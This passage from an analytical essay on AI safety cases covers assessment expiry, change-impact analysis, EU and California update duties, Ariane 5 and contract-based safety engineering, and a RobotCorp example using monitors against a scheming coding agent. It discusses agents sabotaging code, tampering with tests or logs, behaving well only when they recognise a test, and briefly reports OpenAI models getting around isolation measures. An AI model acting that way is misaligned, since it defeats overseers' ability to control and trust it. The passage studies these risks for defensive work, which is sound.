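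The August report came with a coverage date, the last day of the period it assessed. The Next Web gives this as 15 July, 30 days before publication. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that Anthropic hadn't yet released Claude Opus 5 on that date. A coverage date shows how recent the evidence is but doesn't set when the report expires. If Anthropic took the full six months it allows itself between reports, the evidence in the August report would be almost seven months old by the time the next report replaced it.

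System cards and special updates cover some of the time between reports. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the alignment risk as low and refers readers to the August report for why it is no longer very low. The card also describes the two models as Anthropic's strongest yet at cyber tasks. The August report can explain why Anthropic became less certain, but showing that "low" is still right for the new models requires testing them.

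### How long a capability margin lasts

An inability argument stops covering newer models once they have used up its margin below the dangerous level. Suppose that the dangerous level is *m* times the current one and that capability doubles every *D* months. After *t* months, capability has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*), so the margin runs out when this equals *m*:

*t* = *D* × log₂(*m*)

If capability doubles every three months, a margin of 4 lasts six months, because it equals two doublings. At that rate, the two limits in Anthropic's older policy, six months and a fourfold increase, would fall at the same time.

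Anthropic's July policy gives a ninefold yearly increase in effective compute as an example of normal progress, with a factor of three from more computing power and another three from better algorithms. At that rate, effective compute doubles about every 3.8 months. Anthropic would treat twice that rate of progress, or an 81-fold increase a year, as a sign that AI might be dramatically speeding up AI research.

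| Growth in a year | Doubling time | Margin of 2 lasts | Margin of 4 lasts | Margin of 8 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3.8 months | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 11.4 months |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 81-fold | 1.9 months | 1.9 months | 3.8 months | 5.7 months |

Doubling the margin adds only one doubling time. A developer that expected ninefold growth and scheduled its next assessment seven months ahead would leave a gap of more than three months if growth were 81-fold.

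The formula is only a rough guide. Effective compute measures what went into a model, and a particular dangerous skill may grow faster or slower than effective compute does, or appear suddenly. Developers release models at intervals, so a single release can use up several months' margin in a day, as Mythos Preview may have done. The starting point may also be wrong, since a developer who tests with too small a token budget could already have lost a margin of 4 when the period begins.

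Google DeepMind builds a margin of this kind into its testing by setting an alert threshold below each critical capability level. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, DeepMind explained that if a frontier model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests won't reach the critical level.

The assumption is sound only if the alert threshold is low enough for the interval between tests. With tests every six months and ninefold yearly growth, capability triples between tests, so the alert threshold can be at most a third of the critical level. With 81-fold growth, it can be at most a ninth. If DeepMind set the threshold at a third and growth were 81-fold, a model just below the threshold could have a successor at the critical level after three months.

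Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one cyber capability, and DeepMind planned more frequent tests in response. The alert system worked as intended, because the warning came while the model was still below the critical level. The scheming case for the same model had no equivalent alert that could end its four-month period early.

### Change-impact analysis and dynamic safety cases

Engineers in older industries don't rewrite a whole safety case whenever a part changes. They carry out a change-impact analysis, which for an AI system might go like this:

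1. Describe the change, including any new tools, users or permissions that come with it.
2. Find every claim, test result and assumption that depends on what has changed.
3. Decide whether each one still holds, needs a quick check or needs new evidence.
4. Look for threats that the change creates and the old argument never considered.

Suppose a developer gives its chatbot a memory that lasts between conversations. The filters still work on single messages, so their test results stand. But a claim that they catch harmful projects needs new evidence, because a user can now spread a project over 50 conversations. In the fourth step, the developer might realise that someone could plant instructions in the memory for the model to follow later. It wouldn't have found this threat by tracing the old claims, since none of them mentioned memory.

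Anthropic's list for Opus 4.1 was a manual change-impact analysis of the first three kinds of work. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposed automating part of this job with two methods borrowed from self-driving cars. The first is to write the argument in a form that software can check, linking each claim to its evidence and to the current state of the system. If the developer replaces the model, the software can flag every claim whose evidence came from the old one. The second is the safety performance indicator, a measurement tied to a claim that triggers a review when it crosses a set limit.

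They demonstrated the idea on the cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues. These invented indicators show how it could work for such a case:

| Claim | Indicator | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|
| The model is weaker than a cybersecurity apprentice | Best score on the hacking exercises, by anyone | The score uses up half the margin |
| Testers used the best available scaffold | Scores on public leaderboards | An outsider beats the testers' result by 5 points |
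| The developer would notice misuse | Share of planted test requests that monitors catch | The share falls below 95 per cent |
| The case is up to date | Days since the last full assessment | 180 days |

People still decide how to respond to a flag. Cârlan and colleagues also stress that the first argument has to be right, especially for the most severe harms, because updating a poor argument quickly doesn't improve it. A dynamic case for Anthropic's public products would not have exposed the unfiltered contractor platforms, because none of its claims covered them, so no indicator would have measured them.

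Indicators can also fail in a way that looks reassuring, since a logging fault like the one on those platforms would make recorded violations fall to zero. The planted requests in the third row avoid this problem because the share that monitors catch would also fall to zero, which would expose the fault.

### Legal duties to update

The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice comes closest to a legal version of these triggers. Developers who sign it send the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks from a model are acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to think this justification has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power when the model runs, changes in how other systems use the model, serious incidents, and discoveries that cast doubt on the original tests.

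If the developer causes the change deliberately, it has to complete the new assessment before it puts the changed model on the market. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model and what it can do in practice haven't changed, or if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month.

The Code also allows a lighter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already fully assessed. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee new kinds of risk or know of differences that would materially increase existing ones. Like Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4.1, this process covers a new model by comparing it with an earlier one, but it limits capability more strictly. Opus 4.1 was a moderate improvement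 on Opus 4, so it might not have qualified.

California's SB 53 has fewer triggers for reporting and review. A large developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and must review its safety framework at least once a year. In a year of ninefold growth, up to three doublings could pass before the law required another review of the framework.

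### Small updates that add up

Fully reassessing every update would be expensive and sometimes harmful. If a developer finds a way to make its model refuse a new kind of attack, users are safer getting the fix today than after two months of review. Most updates also have little effect on catastrophic risk. These are good reasons to exempt patches, as Anthropic does.

A series of exempt updates can add up to a large increase in capability. Suppose that each update makes a model 5 per cent better at a dangerous task, and that the developer treats any increase under 10 per cent as minor, so every update is exempt. After 29 updates, the model is more than four times as capable as at the start, which is enough to use up a margin of 4. With weekly updates, this would take less than seven months.

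The developer can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version it fully assessed instead of with the previous update. Anthropic's pilot list used both kinds of comparison. It measured gains in reasoning from Opus 4, which stayed fixed, but increases in training from the previous covered model. Three successive models, each with four times the pretraining compute of the one before, would satisfy the second rule and end up with 64 times the compute of the original. The fixed comparison with Opus 4 would probably have caught them much earlier. Changes can also accumulate under the exemption for patches if a patched model counts as "previously evaluated" when the next patch arrives.

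Changes can also combine in ways that a running total wouldn't predict. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but might have caused the problem together. One small change may also be enough to alter a model's alignment, as Betley's experiment with insecure code showed. That amount of training would almost certainly fall below Anthropic's 5 per cent limit, so the exemption depends heavily on its other condition, that the developer has good reason to expect no change in alignment.

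A developer could reasonably run the same short set of tests on every update, and run the full assessment only when the total change reaches half the margin or six months have passed, whichever comes first. The short set should test behaviour as well as capability, and check whether the model has become better at recognising tests. Otherwise a small update could make the model look safer only because it had learned to behave well when it recognises a test.

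## How safety engineering handles interfaces between systems

A new model version can invalidate a safety case written for the old one. A part can also become unsafe without changing, when someone puts it into a different system. The best-known example is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, which ended in an explosion about 40 seconds after the ignition sequence began.

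### Ariane 5

Ariane 5 steered with the help of an inertial reference system, a unit that measures which way a rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The unit and its software were practically the same as on Ariane 4, where they had worked well. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces what went wrong:

1. Part of the software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had wanted this on earlier Ariane rockets so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, and it had helped them once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it.
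2. The alignment software calculated a number related to horizontal speed. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew much larger than it ever had before.
3. The software tried to convert the number into a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. The conversion failed and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error.
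4. The back-up unit was no help. It ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier.
5. The main unit sent diagnostic data to the rocket's central computer, which treated the data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred.
6. The rocket veered, began to break up under the force of the air, and destroyed itself as designed.

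The alignment software would have switched itself off about ten seconds later.

The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the value related to horizontal speed, this was true on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the decision, but the Board found no justification for it in the source code and no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to check it. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against that trajectory.

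Simulations of the whole flight could still have exposed the problem, but the engineers replaced the unit with a software imitation, partly because they considered the real one fully qualified. The Board accepted their technical reasons but thought it risky to assume that separate tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for Ariane 5. When investigators later ran the real software with the real trajectory, it failed exactly as it had in flight.

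The Board also criticised the unit's specification for not stating the restrictions on its use, and argued that such a statement should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. The European Space Agency responded in *Ariane 501* (1996) by promising that equipment makers would explain how their equipment behaves, including when it fails, and that the rocket's designers would explain how they planned to use it in flight.

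### The assume-guarantee rule

The maker of a part can usually offer only a conditional guarantee. Call the guarantee *G* and the condition *C*. To rely on the guarantee in a larger safety case, someone has to complete this argument:

1. If *C* is true, then *G* is true.
2. *C* is true in this system.
3. Therefore *G* is true in this system.

The part's maker can establish the first line, but the second is about the larger system, so someone who knows that system must establish it. For Ariane, *C* was that the alignment number would stay within the 16-bit limit, and *G* was that the unit would keep supplying correct measurements. The first line was true for both rockets, but the second was true only for Ariane 4.

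The argument can fail at the second line in three ways. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Failure | Ariane 5 | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| *C* is unstated | The specification didn't give the limit | A developer tests a model without web access and doesn't mention this |
| *C* has no owner | The supplier had no trajectory to check against, and the rocket's engineers considered the unit qualified | The developer expects customers to vet users, and customers expect the developer to |
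| *C* stops being true | The unit moved to a faster rocket | A customer gives the model new tools after the tests |

Two conditional guarantees can also depend on each other. Suppose a developer shows that its model is safe if the customer's monitoring works, and the customer shows that its monitoring works if the model doesn't try to evade it. Both claims may be correct, yet together they don't show that the model is safe or that the monitoring works. One of the parties has to prove its conclusion without assuming the other's.

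When the guarantee is a probability, a doubtful condition can make a strong guarantee nearly worthless:

P(*G* fails) ≤ P(*C* fails) + P(*G* fails when *C* holds)

Suppose a part fails once in 10,000 uses when *C* holds, and *C* fails once in 100 uses. The lowest limit anyone can then put on the part's failure rate is 0.0101, or about 1 in 100. Making the part ten times more reliable would barely change that limit, but halving the failures of *C* would almost halve it.

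### Modular safety cases and contracts

Aircraft makers needed conditional guarantees when they began to run many functions on shared computers, which they could reconfigure during an aircraft's life. Writing a new safety case for every configuration would have cancelled much of the benefit. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, proposed dividing the case into modules, each with a published interface that lists what the module shows, the evidence and context it uses, and everything it needs from other modules. Kelly cites Ariane 5 as an example of what can happen when context stays hidden inside a part.

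To join two modules, an engineer first checks whether a claim that one module needs matches a claim that the other supports. The engineer then checks that the modules' evidence and context are consistent and that every cross-reference points to something that exists, and records the result in a contract. If somebody later rewrites one module and it still satisfies its contract, the other modules can stay as they are.

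Checking consistency is the hardest step. One module might assume that two pieces of equipment fail independently, while a diagram in another module shows that they share a power supply. A reviewer who read either module alone could find it sound. Kelly also warns that modules for every part don't make a complete safety case, because interactions between the parts need their own modules.

Kelly's later paper, *Managing Complex Safety Cases*, describes safety objectives "falling down the cracks" when each team assumes that another is dealing with them. A contract helps with these hidden coverage gaps because it has to name the module that supports each claim, but it can't help with a threat that nobody has turned into a claim.

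Engineers have tried contracts in industry. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, refined the method after an industrial case study in avionics. Šljivo and Gallina generated parts of a safety argument from contracts that pair assumptions with guarantees. They tested the idea on a separately developed component that was reused in a wheel loader.

### Conditions passed to the user in cars and railways

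Suppliers of car parts often develop a chip or piece of software without knowing which car it will go into. The industry calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier guesses what safety requirements a car maker will have, builds the part to meet them, and writes a safety case on that basis. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, explains what the supplier hands over and what the buyer must then do.

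The supplier provides a safety manual that lists the assumed requirements and the "assumptions of use", meaning the conditions the buyer has to meet. The buyer checks both lists against the actual car. If either list doesn't match the car, the buyer has to add safety measures or choose another part. The buyer also has to justify any departure from the manual. ZVEI warns that buyers can easily overlook how much work this takes.

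One of ZVEI's worked examples is software that locks a car's steering column when the car is parked. The software receives the car's speed from another computer. If it receives a false speed of zero while the car is moving, it could lock the wheel on the road even though it is working correctly. The analysis therefore adds a check on each speed message. It also makes the designers of the wider system, rather than the team that discovered the problem, responsible for supplying a speed signal that meets the strictest of the industry's safety levels.

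Railways divide the work into three types of safety case. Kelly describes them with the example of a points machine, which moves the rails at a junction:

- A generic product case argues that the machine is safe in a variety of applications.
- A generic application case argues that it is safe in a certain type of junction.
- A specific application case argues that it is safe in one particular signalling scheme.

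Each case can cite the one above it, so the engineers of a new scheme don't have to prove again that the machine works. The European standard for railway signalling also requires every safety case to include a part on related safety cases, where the author lists the cases it depends on and shows that the scheme meets their conditions. The latest edition, CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), still covers generic systems and specific applications.

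Railway engineers call the conditions that a supplier passes on to its customers "safety-related application conditions". Bitsch, Feucht and Gough (2009, *Safety-Related Application Conditions*) write that railway standards prescribe these conditions, but that they can easily cause difficulties for the people who must apply them. A supplier could protect itself with a very long list, which might make it hard for customers to find the most important conditions.

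Regulators limit how much a customer can rely on the supplier's work. In the safety case template from CRR, Ireland's railway regulator, generic cases may support an application for authorisation, but only a case for the specific project can justify it. RISSB's *Systems Safety Assurance* (2018), a guideline for Australian railways, states that a rail authority can't legally transfer its safety duty. A supplier can therefore agree to prove safety claims, but the operator remains responsible for the railway.

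### STPA and parts that work as specified

A contract can include only the conditions that somebody has thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding more of them. Leveson and Thomas wrote its standard handbook. Older methods mostly look for parts that fail, while STPA also looks for harm that occurs even when every part meets its requirements, as with the rental cars stranded on the Washington ferries.

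According to Leveson, it is safe to study the parts of a system separately only if they operate independently and behave the same alone as they do together. There must also be no feedback loops, and it must be possible to examine the interactions one pair of parts at a time. A system that depends heavily on software often doesn't meet these conditions.

The Mars Polar Lander had to switch off its descent engines as soon as sensors in its legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs in flight also set off the sensors. Engineers knew about these false signals but hadn't put them in the software's requirements, possibly because the software wasn't supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to spread the processor's workload, so, as on Ariane 5, a program was running when nobody needed it. The software therefore registered a landing and shut down the engines 40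 metres above the surface.

An STPA analyst draws the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon. Shutting down the engines is safe on the ground but disastrous at an altitude of 40 metres, so the analyst would ask how the software determines whether the vehicle has landed.

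The same questions work for an AI coding agent. Suppose a reviewer approves a change, the agent then tidies the code, and an automatic system adds the tidied version to the product. The agent was allowed to edit, the reviewer read everything on the screen, and the automatic system required an approval. Each step was done correctly, but nobody reviewed the code that went into the product. An analyst who asked when adding a change would be dangerous would probably find this problem quickly. The remedy is to tie each approval to an exact version of the code.

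Leveson reports that in comparisons, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. She developed STPA, so her account may be favourable, but the examples in the handbook make a good case for looking beyond broken parts.

### Hazards in systems of systems

A system of systems is a group of systems that can each operate alone but also work together, such as the ships, aircraft and radars of an air defence network. Redmond (2007), in *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique*, sorted the hazards that arise when such systems combine. Most of the examples there are military. These invented ones show how the same hazards could arise among AI agents:

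| Hazard | How it arises | Example with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | A failure passes through a defined connection | One agent's mistaken summary leads another to delete live data |
| Proximity | One system affects another outside any defined connection | An agent follows instructions in a file that another agent left on a shared disk |
| Resource | Systems compete for something limited | So many agents run at once that the monitor skips some of their work |
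| Reconfiguration | Systems join or leave, and information is lost | A new control program starts up without the list of suspended agents |
| Interoperability | Two systems interpret a message differently | "Approved" means "passed the tests" to one agent and "a person agreed" to another |

Redmond's main example of an interface hazard is an incident in which American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over Iraq. A radar aircraft had correctly identified the helicopters as friendly, but the fighter pilots received information that labelled them as unidentified.

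Redmond finds interface hazards by listing, for each system, the bad inputs that could harm it or spoil its outputs, and the bad outputs it could send to other systems. A computer program then searches for chains that begin with a failure in one system and end with an accident in another. Redmond demonstrated this on America's missile defence network. The method covers only interface hazards, and Redmond expects any analysis of a system of systems to be incomplete, because such systems are large and keep changing their configuration. Whoever accepts the remaining risk therefore has to allow for undiscovered hazards.

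Redmond also argues that joining systems adds no new source of energy, so it creates new ways for existing kinds of accident to happen but no new kinds. This makes sense for missiles but less for AI, where two models can together do harm that neither could do alone.

Simpler methods can also find hazards between systems. In *Controlling interactions with other systems*, Javed, Muram and Punnekkat describe a quarry where driverless trucks work alongside loaders and excavators with human drivers. The analysts examined the whole site first, then the interactions between machines, and then each machine. At every level they applied prompts such as "no", "more", "late" and "incorrect". For "late", for example, they asked what would happen if a truck's position reached the control system after a delay.

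### RobotCorp and the missing component case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* is a rare attempt to apply this kind of engineering to a frontier model. It uses the example of RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The company's safety case must show that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm includes any death and any loss above the company's $10 million limit.

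| RobotCorp assures | RobotCorp relies on without assuring |
|---|---|
| The agent as configured, with RobotCorp's own scaffold and permissions | The base agent as Google supplies it |
| Controls that check the agent's code | The internet and the wider network |
| Robot features that limit the harm from bad code | RobotCorp's corporate functions |
| Monitoring for attacks by the agent on other company systems | Laws, regulators and the person who makes the decision |

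The researchers first tried to use Google DeepMind's scheming case as a component safety case for the base agent, meaning a case for one part that others can build on. This didn't work, mainly because RobotCorp lacks DeepMind's oversight and has a much lower harm threshold.

They then widened RobotCorp's system boundary to include its software development process and the robots themselves, and designed new controls. One control checks for attacks that the agent has spread across several harmless-looking changes. Another prevents the engineer who reviews a change from seeing the agent's explanation of it. Physical limits on the robots provide a second line of defence. To deal with conditions that stop being true, another rule limits the agent to proposing code after any change to the model version, the scaffold or the permissions, until RobotCorp has validated the new set-up.

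RobotCorp's case is far from finished. The researchers haven't gathered evidence for the new controls, and they changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund further work. The way they divide up the risk also shows how much still depends on other arguments:

| Source of harm | Share of the 1 in 10,000 | Who makes the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | A separate safety case |
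| Honest mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | A separate safety case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | This safety case |

Three quarters of the allowance belongs to safety cases outside the project that somebody would still have to write. In the last row, the draft assigns the full 1 in 40,000 to harm through the robots' code. That leaves nothing for harm the agent does directly to RobotCorp's systems, although the researchers note they haven't yet set those allocations. A real company would have to settle these numbers before anyone could rely on the total.

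The study's main finding about AI developers is that they don't currently supply component safety cases, so every customer with a safety-critical use has to build its own safety argument around a model it can't fully examine. The researchers call this "a major structural problem" for a technology with millions of downstream users. They worked with one fictional company and one published case and didn't survey developers, some of whom may share more with large customers in private. But DeepMind's case was the closest thing the researchers had to a component case, and DeepMind hadn't written it for customers.

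They recommend that developers state the conditions of use, describe how the model can fail or be attacked, and publish test results that customers can use in their own safety cases. They doubt that inability arguments will remain available for the most capable models and know of no component case based on alignment. A realistic component case would therefore probably be about control.

For example, a developer might supply a coding agent together with a monitor. Its guarantee could be that when a red team told the agent to sabotage code, no more than 5 per cent of the harmful changes got past the monitor. The developer would need to pass on at least three conditions:

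| Condition | Who shows it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The model version, tools, permissions and type of code match those in the tests | The developer announces model changes; RobotCorp's software lead checks the rest | Compare the live set-up with the tested one before each software release |
| The agent can't alter the monitor, the tests or the logs | RobotCorp's security team | Try to alter them from the agent's account every week |
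| RobotCorp suspends the agent after the first confirmed sabotage attempt | RobotCorp's head of engineering | Plant a harmful change and time the response |

The third condition strongly affects how much protection the monitor provides. If an agent makes 100 attempts at a harmful change and the monitor has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99 per cent. If RobotCorp suspends the agent at the first detection, before it can try again, a harmful change gets through only if the monitor misses the first attempt, and the chance falls to 5 per cent. Whether the monitor is a useful safeguard or almost none therefore depends on how quickly the agent is suspended, which only the customer controls.

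Even 5 per cent is 2,000 times the target of 1 in 40,000, so RobotCorp would have to show that its other safeguards, together with the chance that the agent never attempts sabotage, reduce the risk by that further factor.

### Whether contracts suit general-purpose models

Ariane's hidden condition was a single number with a known limit. "Similar code to the tests" is a much vaguer condition, because a language model accepts any text and nobody can list all the features of that text that affect its behaviour. If the developer tested its agent on website code, two competent engineers could disagree about whether the results apply to code for a robot arm. The guarantee can be just as vague, since "the agent writes safe code" doesn't define what counts as a failure.

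General-purpose models also have many abilities that a particular customer doesn't need. Car makers face a smaller version of this problem when a generic part includes functions that a certain car won't use. ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard, lets them solve it by making sure those functions are switched off. The Ariane Board similarly recommended that no software function run in flight unless the rocket needs it. RobotCorp can't be nearly as certain of switching off its agent's knowledge of network attacks.

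The most serious difference is that an AI agent might affect whether the conditions hold. A steering lock doesn't tamper with the speed signal, but a coding agent may write some of the tests that the company later cites as evidence, or help build the tools that check its code, which may then miss the same faults the agent does. RobotCorp's case treats this as a separate route to harm. The customer has to show that a condition holds even if the agent tries to make it false, which is much harder than checking a rocket's trajectory.

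One reply is to write contracts about the software around the model. A contract such as "this account can't change the logs" is about as precise as a numerical limit, and an engineer can test it. Such contracts would prevent a good deal of harm, but only harm that requires the forbidden access, so they wouldn't stop an agent from giving an engineer bad advice. These controls can also fail, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026 when its models got around the measures meant to isolate them.

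A developer could also follow the railways and write a component case for one class of uses, such as coding agents whose work people review. This would make the tests more relevant and the conditions easier to state. It would not help customers whose uses fall outside the class, and even customers within it would need to test their own set-up because scaffolds differ so much.

Engineers can also use statistics to describe behaviour that nobody can specify exactly. If a model completes *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This works well for modest claims. But suppose RobotCorp's agent does 10,000 tasks in three months and any failure could cause unacceptable harm. To keep the total risk below 1 in 40,000 by testing alone, the failure rate per task would have to be below 1 in 400 million, which would take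 about 1.2 billion tests without a failure. If other safeguards reduced the risk by a factor of 1,000, it would still take about 1.2 million tests. The tests would also have to resemble RobotCorp's real work, and the agent would have to behave the same way when it recognised a test.

Even a weak contract can be useful, because customers can see from it what the developer isn't promising. The Ariane Board thought that a plain statement of the unit's limits would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory, and writing one would have taken very little effort. But a developer could also use application conditions to push its own work onto customers. For example, it could require customers to detect any misaligned behaviour, but a customer who could do that would hardly need the developer's guarantee.

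## Arguments for narrow and wide boundaries

A developer that passes conditions of use to its customers has chosen a narrow boundary for its own safety case. It argues that the model is safe and leaves each customer to do the same for the product built on it. There are good reasons for dividing the work this way, and also for having one party examine the whole arrangement.

### The case for a narrow boundary

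1. A safety case is useful only if people can test its claims, and a claim about one defined system is easier to test than a claim about everything a company does.
2. A developer can vouch only for what it controls.
3. Whoever changes a system should have to show that the changed system is safe.
4. A developer's safety case should therefore cover the model as supplied, in settings the developer runs, and leave the rest to others.

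The first premise fits how testers work. A team that spends a month attacking one chatbot's filter will learn how often the filter fails, but no similar experiment can test the claim that "our company's activities are safe". Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so a claim to cover all misuse often has no such list to support it.

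A narrow boundary isn't always a precise one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, show that a model is hard to define for legal purposes. If a law covers models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, someone has to decide whether to count the compute used to generate the training data or spent on a failed run that the developer restarted. A company is often easier to delimit because it has a payroll, a list of accounts and a known set of computers. The need for precision is a good reason to make small claims that evidence can support, but it doesn't show that the boundary should enclose a single model.

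The second premise is plausible because a developer's claims about what strangers will do are partly guesswork, but engineers often vouch for systems under conditions they don't control. The designers of a dam can't control the rain, so they choose the largest flood the dam must survive and show that it would. A stated modification budget sets the same kind of limit for fine-tuning.

Control also supports a wider boundary than the public product, since a developer controls its own training runs, internal use and contractors' accounts.

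The third premise is that a company that modifies a model knows what it changed and profits from the change. If the original developer had to answer for every modification, it would have a strong reason to forbid most of them, including many useful ones.

However, the modifier may be unable to do the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that users can rarely detect dangerous properties that a model acquired in training, such as a tendency to deceive, and may themselves be the victims. They criticise HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required many businesses to write risk plans for the AI systems they used, and to answer technical questions that expert researchers might be unable to answer. A hospital that connects a model to its appointment system can test the connection, but it can't find out whether the model learned during training to hide its mistakes. The duty should therefore fall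 on the modifier when the change creates the risk, and on the developer when the risk was already in the model.

### The case for a wide boundary

1. Whether a model causes harm depends on the whole arrangement of models, software, people and rules around it.
2. Only the developer can see some of the routes to harm.
3. When several parties write narrow cases, a threat may have no owner.
4. The developer should therefore assess the whole arrangement.

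Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for something like the first premise, writing that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se." In one of their examples, a developer has a powerful agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might be safe enough alone, but together they could create a serious risk. Other threats don't come from any property of a model. For example, a foreign state might steal a secret training method, or a company might quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such thefts.

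Feakins and colleagues reach a similar view from safety engineering. They object to Hilton and colleagues' proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", which would cover only the first and longest phase of training. They think decisions at one stage affect the others, so splitting the case loses the overall view of safety. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving a decision already made. They think a company's safety culture matters more as its models become more capable, whereas they read Hilton and colleagues as treating arguments about culture as relevant only to weaker systems.

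Taken literally, the first premise sets no limit on the boundary, because the weather, the law and rival companies also affect how much harm a model does. Safety engineers often divide large safety cases into parts and join them with contracts. The premise shows that somebody has to examine the connections between the parts, but it doesn't show that one document must contain everything. The criticism by Feakins and colleagues still applies to frontier AI, because developers rarely supply the component cases that the contracts would join.

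The second premise is strongest for internal use, a part of the safety case that no customer could write. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, explain that the risk depends on which tasks staff give a model, what it may access and how the company monitors it. These details change constantly, so a replica built for outside testers may soon be out of date.

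But a developer can overlook a route it could easily see, as Anthropic did with its contractor platforms. It can't see other routes, such as what a stranger does with downloaded weights, or the half of a task that an attacker gives to another company's model. The premise therefore supports extending the boundary to the edge of the developer's own computers and accounts, but gives little reason to extend it further.

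A wide boundary can hide threats without an owner just as well as a narrow one can. If a safety case covers only the public chatbot, a reader can ask who wrote the case for internal use, but that question seems unnecessary when a company announces that one report covers all its activities. With either kind of boundary, the company can fix this by naming a person responsible for each threat.

The parts of the two arguments that survive these objections are compatible. A developer can use a wide boundary to look for threats, then make a narrow, testable claim about each one, provided that somebody checks the claims against the full list. This takes more work than writing a case for one product. The developer will also find some threats it can do little about, and would have to decide openly what to do with them.

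### Assessing a company instead of a model

METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered February and March of that year. It examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) argues that, for risks from misalignment, assessing a company periodically is much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model when it goes on sale. METR also credits its access and the breadth of its analysis for letting it bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. This is some evidence that wide claims need not be vague.

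| | Assessment of one model | Assessment of a company |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A planned release | A date in the calendar |
| What it examines | One version and its safeguards | All the relevant models and how staff use them |
| What it does well | Detailed tests of a particular capability | Unreleased models, combinations of models, shared monitoring |
| What it tends to miss | Use before release | Details of each model, and changes after the period ends |

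Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a legal version of this proposal. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, although it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the law to companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI.

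Some proponents of a wide boundary compare AI developers with banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A drug company usually can't make a drug more dangerous after shipping it, so regulators can sensibly approve one drug at a time. The bank comparison works well for a model that its developer hosts, because the developer can switch off a filter or connect a new tool at any time. Published weights are more like a drug, so it makes more sense to assess the model before release.

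Regulating companies also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. A company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and report separately before any decision likely to cause a large gain in capability, whether it called that decision a release, an update or a new product.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also explain that a law shouldn't apply only to models with known dangerous properties, because developers would then have a reason not to look for such properties. A safety case would create the same problem if its scope included only threats the company had already studied.

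A company might try to escape such a law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers the trick would be obvious. They are more worried about dangerous models well behind the frontier. If many small firms could build a model that gave real help with biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold would miss most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they "do not have any very good answer" to this.

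Even a wide boundary leaves something out. METR's report examined four companies, so it can't support a conclusion about any other developer. Anthropic's August report covers the whole company but considers only three threats: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* notes that the list isn't exhaustive. A customer using Claude to attack a hospital's network, for example, would seem to fall under none of the three. Anthropic does record that it left some things out of the misalignment section, under a heading for considerations outside its scope.

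### Who can find an omission

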